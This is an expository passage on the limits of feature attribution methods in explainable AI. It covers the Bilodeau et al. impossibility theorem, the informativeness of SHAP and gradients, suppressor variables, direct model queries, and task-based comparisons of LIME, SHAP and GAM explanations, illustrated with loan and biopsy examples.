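With complicated models, even someone who knows the baseline can't tell from the attributions which way to change a feature. Suppose a model's only feature is savings, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant's value is 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), however the score varies between those points. The table shows four models. Each has a score of 0 at the baseline, and its score keeps moving in the same direction just past 1 as it did just before.

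| How the score changes as savings rise from 0 to 1 | Attribution | Effect of saving 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Climbs to 2 at 0.5, then falls to 1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Climbs to 1 at 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |
| Climbs to 1 at 0.5, then falls to 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

An applicant who learns only that savings have an attribution of 1 can't know whether to save more, save less or do nothing. If the attribution is 0, she may conclude that savings don't matter, although they do in the last model.

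Sundararajan and colleagues used a function like the third one to criticise plain gradients, which give the feature 0 because the score is flat at the input. They considered this a fault because the feature had raised the score above its baseline. But 0 is the right answer to a different question, whether a small change to the feature would help.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this kind of example. The result concerns a user who wants to know how a model behaves near an input and uses some rule to infer the answer from the attributions. The rule can be as simple as "say yes if the attribution is positive" or much more complex, and it may involve randomness.

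Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Its sensitivity is the probability that it says "yes" when the true answer is yes, in the least favourable model. Its specificity is the probability that it says "no" when the true answer is no, again in the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the attributions and says "yes" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which add up to 1. The theorem states that if the attribution method is complete and linear and the possible models are flexible enough, then for every rule

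sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

So no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose two ways a model could behave near the input, one for which the answer is yes and one for which it is no. For example, the score might rise with income in the first and fall in the second.
2. Build a model for each from separate functions of the features, and let both give the same score at the input itself.
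3. Away from the input, bend the income function of one model until its average over the baseline data equals that of the other. A flexible class of models allows this, as long as some of the baseline data lie outside the region the user is asking about.
4. By linearity and completeness, the attribution of income is its value at the input minus its baseline average. The two models therefore have the same attribution for income, and they also agree on every other feature.
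5. The rule receives the same numbers in both cases, so it says "yes" with the same probability q. Its sensitivity is at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q.

A refused applicant who wants recourse needs to know whether raising a feature would raise her score. The proof uses two models with the same attributions, and raising the feature would raise her score in only one of them, so she can't tell from the attributions whether it would help.

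An analyst looking for a spurious pattern wants to know whether the model's score responds to a feature at all. Attributions can mislead the analyst in either direction, as the third and fourth models in the table show. In the third model, savings have a large attribution, but changing them within a wide range around the input has no effect on the score. In the fourth, savings have an attribution of 0 but a strong effect.

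The result is less worrying for a hospital tag that is either present or absent. If the baseline is the same image without the tag, the tag's attribution is exactly the change in score from adding it, which is what the analyst wants to know. The result becomes a problem when the baseline is something else, such as a black image, or when the analyst cares about values other than the two being compared.

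### What happened in trained networks

The theorem is about worst-case models, which training might rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how well different attribution methods revealed the behaviour of trained neural networks. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. In some tests, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME outperformed them.

The theorem does not cover these simpler methods because they are not complete. They also come closer to measuring what the tests evaluated, because they are based on how the score changes near the input rather than how it differs from the score at a distant baseline.

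But a gradient can be just as misleading about larger changes. Suppose

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

This function stays within 0.01 of a straight upward line, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. An applicant who relied on the gradient might conclude that more savings would sharply lower her score, when any sizeable increase would raise it. The difference from a baseline of 0 describes the effect of savings much better here.

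### Where the theorem doesn't apply

The theorem needs a class of models that can behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks can easily do this, but linear models can't. In a linear model, SHAP gives feature i

φ_i = w_i × (x_i − average of x_i),

where w_i is the feature's weight. The refused man had an attribution of −0.4 for income, an income of 30 and an average to compare it with of 40. Dividing −0.4 by −10 gives a weight of 0.04, which tells him what every extra €1,000 is worth at any income.

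The theorem also assumes that the user has only the attributions for one input. Someone who also knows that the bank never lowers a score because of higher savings can rule out two of the four models in the table. One applicant's explanation gives a single point on a plot of attribution against savings, but someone with attributions for many people can plot many points. In a model without interactions, these points trace the shape of the savings function, so they would show whether the score is rising, falling or flat near 1.

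A different baseline can also make the attributions more useful. For example, the refused man would have qualified with an income of 35, a debt of 10 and two years in his job. Attributions measured against that baseline are 0.2 for income, 0.3 for debt and 0.3 for years employed, which add up to the 0.8 he was missing. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) develops this idea for models with interactions. It divides the path to the counterfactual into small steps, instead of splitting the effect of each interaction equally among its features. The attributions then explain how a particular set of changes reverses the decision, but someone still has to choose the changes.

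New methods with the same formal properties are less likely to help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual requirements, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar attributions.

### Explanations that rule nothing out

A later result covers more methods. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start with all the models that could have produced a given score for an applicant. An explanation rules out the models that would have received a different explanation. It is informative if the remaining set is less complex, as measured by

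R_n = average of max_f (1/n) Σ_i σ_i f(x_i).

The x_i are n random inputs, and each σ_i is a random label, +1 or −1. If the set contains a matching model for almost any choice of labels, R_n is high, and knowing that the true model is in the set doesn't help much in working out its predictions for other people.

SHAP is uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth. A SHAP explanation depends only on the average score and the scores for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can give any scores to a random sample of other people and still produce the required explanation through its scores for other inputs. A tree of limited depth has too few branches to do this for a large enough sample, so SHAP becomes informative.

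The result also holds for models that add up one deep tree per feature, even though SHAP gives each feature's exact contribution in these models, measured from its average. As in the savings example, if the function can jump anywhere, knowing its exact value at one point doesn't help predict its value at the next.

Günther and colleagues conclude that such explanations are meaningless unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable. That is too strong when someone wants only an account of a past decision. "Your debts lowered your score by 0.3 compared with the average applicant" can be true and worth knowing even if it doesn't help predict anyone else's score. Their conclusion also depends on what the user already knows. An auditor who knows that a lender's decision trees have at most three levels can learn something from SHAP, while an applicant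 who knows nothing about the model can't.

A gradient explanation is informative if it is guaranteed to change only slowly within a certain distance of the input and there is a limit on how steep the model can be. The explanation cards for refused loans use a similar idea. Günther and colleagues also designed a card for SHAP in medical diagnosis. It adds information about how stable the attributions are and whether they are clearly connected to the prediction, which is possible only if the model's interactions are weak.

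### The model and the world

Some users read attributions as facts about the world, such as which symptoms matter for a disease. Two other results show why that is risky.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026) presents a proof about ranking features that carry nearly the same information. The proof checker Lean has verified its core. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together, so that one accurate model relies on income and an equally accurate one relies on savings. A faithful ranking would put income first for one model and savings first for the other. A single ranking for both must therefore be wrong about one of them, unless it can declare a tie. The paper recommends averaging SHAP values over several models, which makes the ranking stable but gives up a strict order among such features. The average suits a researcher who wants to know what predicts repayment in general. It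 is less useful to an applicant whom one particular model has refused, because the other models didn't make the decision.

The other problem concerns features that help a model without being related to what it predicts. Suppose a blood test measures the level of a disease marker plus an error that depends on the temperature of the laboratory. A good model subtracts the effect of the temperature:

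score = test result − temperature effect.

The temperature has no statistical association with the disease, yet it has a weight of −1. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that give importance to such variables. An analyst who sees a high attribution for the laboratory's temperature might mistake it for a spurious pattern like the hospital tags and remove it, which would make the model worse. The attribution is faithful to the model, which does use the temperature, but it doesn't show why the model uses it.

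### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define precisely what they want to know, then run the model on inputs chosen to answer that question. For instance, an applicant might ask whether earning up to €5,000 more would raise her score if nothing else changed. The bank can compute her score at many incomes in that range and count how often it is higher than her current score. This method works for any model and doesn't require a theory of what makes a feature important.

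The computing time depends on the question. Suppose answering a question about a model with ten features takes 20,000 evaluations. That would take 20 seconds at a millisecond per evaluation, but almost three hours with a language model that needs half a second for each. SHAP isn't necessarily faster. Ten features form 1,024 sets, so an exact calculation with a baseline of 100 people needs about 100,000 evaluations, although programs usually reduce this by sampling. Integrated Gradients is much faster because it needs at most a few hundred steps.

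Random queries can also miss rare behaviour. If extra income lowers the score in only 1% of the range, 100 random queries will miss it 37% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it requires 299 queries. The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features can change together. Testing every combination of five values for each of ten features would take almost ten million evaluations.

Most applicants can't query a lender's model, so Huang and Grote's proposal to allow them a few tests matters. Users can also test only what they think to ask about. An analyst who has never heard of laterality markers won't test the effect of moving them. An attribution can help by suggesting a feature to investigate, and a query can then check whether that feature affects the prediction.

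### Comparing methods by task

Since different tasks need different information, researchers have begun to test explanation methods on particular tasks. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed a cheap test to run before an experiment with people. They train a second model, called an agent, on the same information that people would see in the experiment, and measure how often it gives the right answer. If the agent can't do the task with a certain explanation, people probably can't either.

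In one task, the agent or person saw an input, the model's prediction and an explanation, and had to say whether raising a certain feature would raise the output. In another, they saw plots that combined the explanations for 1,000 people, and had to detect a fault in the training data. For 10% of the people with high incomes, the researchers had replaced their age with the average, 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values.

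The researchers recruited 20 online workers for each explanation in each task. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback, then 15 test questions. The table shows the share of correct answers. The agents' results are for the largest amount of data they received. A GAM, or generalized additive model, adds up one curve per feature and serves as its own explanation.

| Explanation | Effect of raising a feature: people | Effect of raising a feature: agent | Faulty data: people | Faulty data: agent |
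|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69.4% | 99.7% | 48.0% | 75.9% |
| SHAP | 41.4% | 64.9% | 67.4% | 100% |
| GAM | 45.7% | 63.5% | 64.4% | 100% |
| None | 48.6% | 60.3% | 40.7% | 67.3% |

LIME was clearly best for the first task, and SHAP and GAM were clearly best for the second. Chen and colleagues had predicted LIME's advantage because its weights approximate the model's slope around the input, which is almost the answer to the first task. SHAP's failure on that task fits the impossibility theorem, although people using SHAP did worse than chance, perhaps because some assumed that a positive attribution means that more of the feature is better.

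The faulty data probably taught the model that people aged exactly 38 tend to earn a lot. That would produce a jump at 38 in a plot of SHAP values against age, while a local slope could easily smooth it away. The agent detected the fault 63.2% of the time with SHAP values for one person, 84% with values for ten people, and 99.8% with values for 100. So the second task doesn't contradict the theorem, because nobody had to solve it with a single set of scores.

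Chen and colleagues compared their agents on a third task, predicting the model's output, with people in an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal. People were right 81.9% of the time with LIME explanations, 75.8% with Anchors and 70.7% without an explanation. The margins of error were 7 to 9 percentage points, so this ranking is much less certain than the other two.

The form of an explanation also affects how hard it is to use. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compared explanations that list decision rules with those that give each feature a weight, and built a computer model of how people reason with them. People found rules harder to recall than weights. They also found questions about changed inputs harder than other questions, whichever form they used. The form that worked best depended heavily on the data.

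All these tasks concern what the model does, but a doctor usually wants to know whether the patient is ill. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) therefore measure an explanation by how much it could improve a decision. In their example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The decision scores 1 if the doctor orders one and the patient is ill, 0 if the doctor orders one and the patient is healthy, and 0.5 if the doctor doesn't order one.

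Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate that a perfect reasoner who saw each patient's data would score 0.12 more than one who treated all patients alike, an improvement of about a quarter. They then estimated how much of this gain a perfect reasoner could get from the explanation alone. Showing the most similar patient with the same predicted label, or with a different one, gave a larger gain than LIME or SHAP, but all four methods gave far less than 0.12.

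Guo and colleagues also proved that a perfect reasoner who already has the patient's data and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. An explanation can therefore improve such a decision only by helping a real doctor use information she already has. This may partly explain why, in a review they cite of 370 studies of decisions made with AI, about half of which included explanations, the explanations did not significantly improve decisions on average. But an average over many tasks can hide large differences like those between LIME and SHAP. Guo and colleagues advise researchers to first estimate how much a perfect reasoner could gain from the data. If that gain is close to zero, no explanation of the model will improve the decision, however faithful it is.
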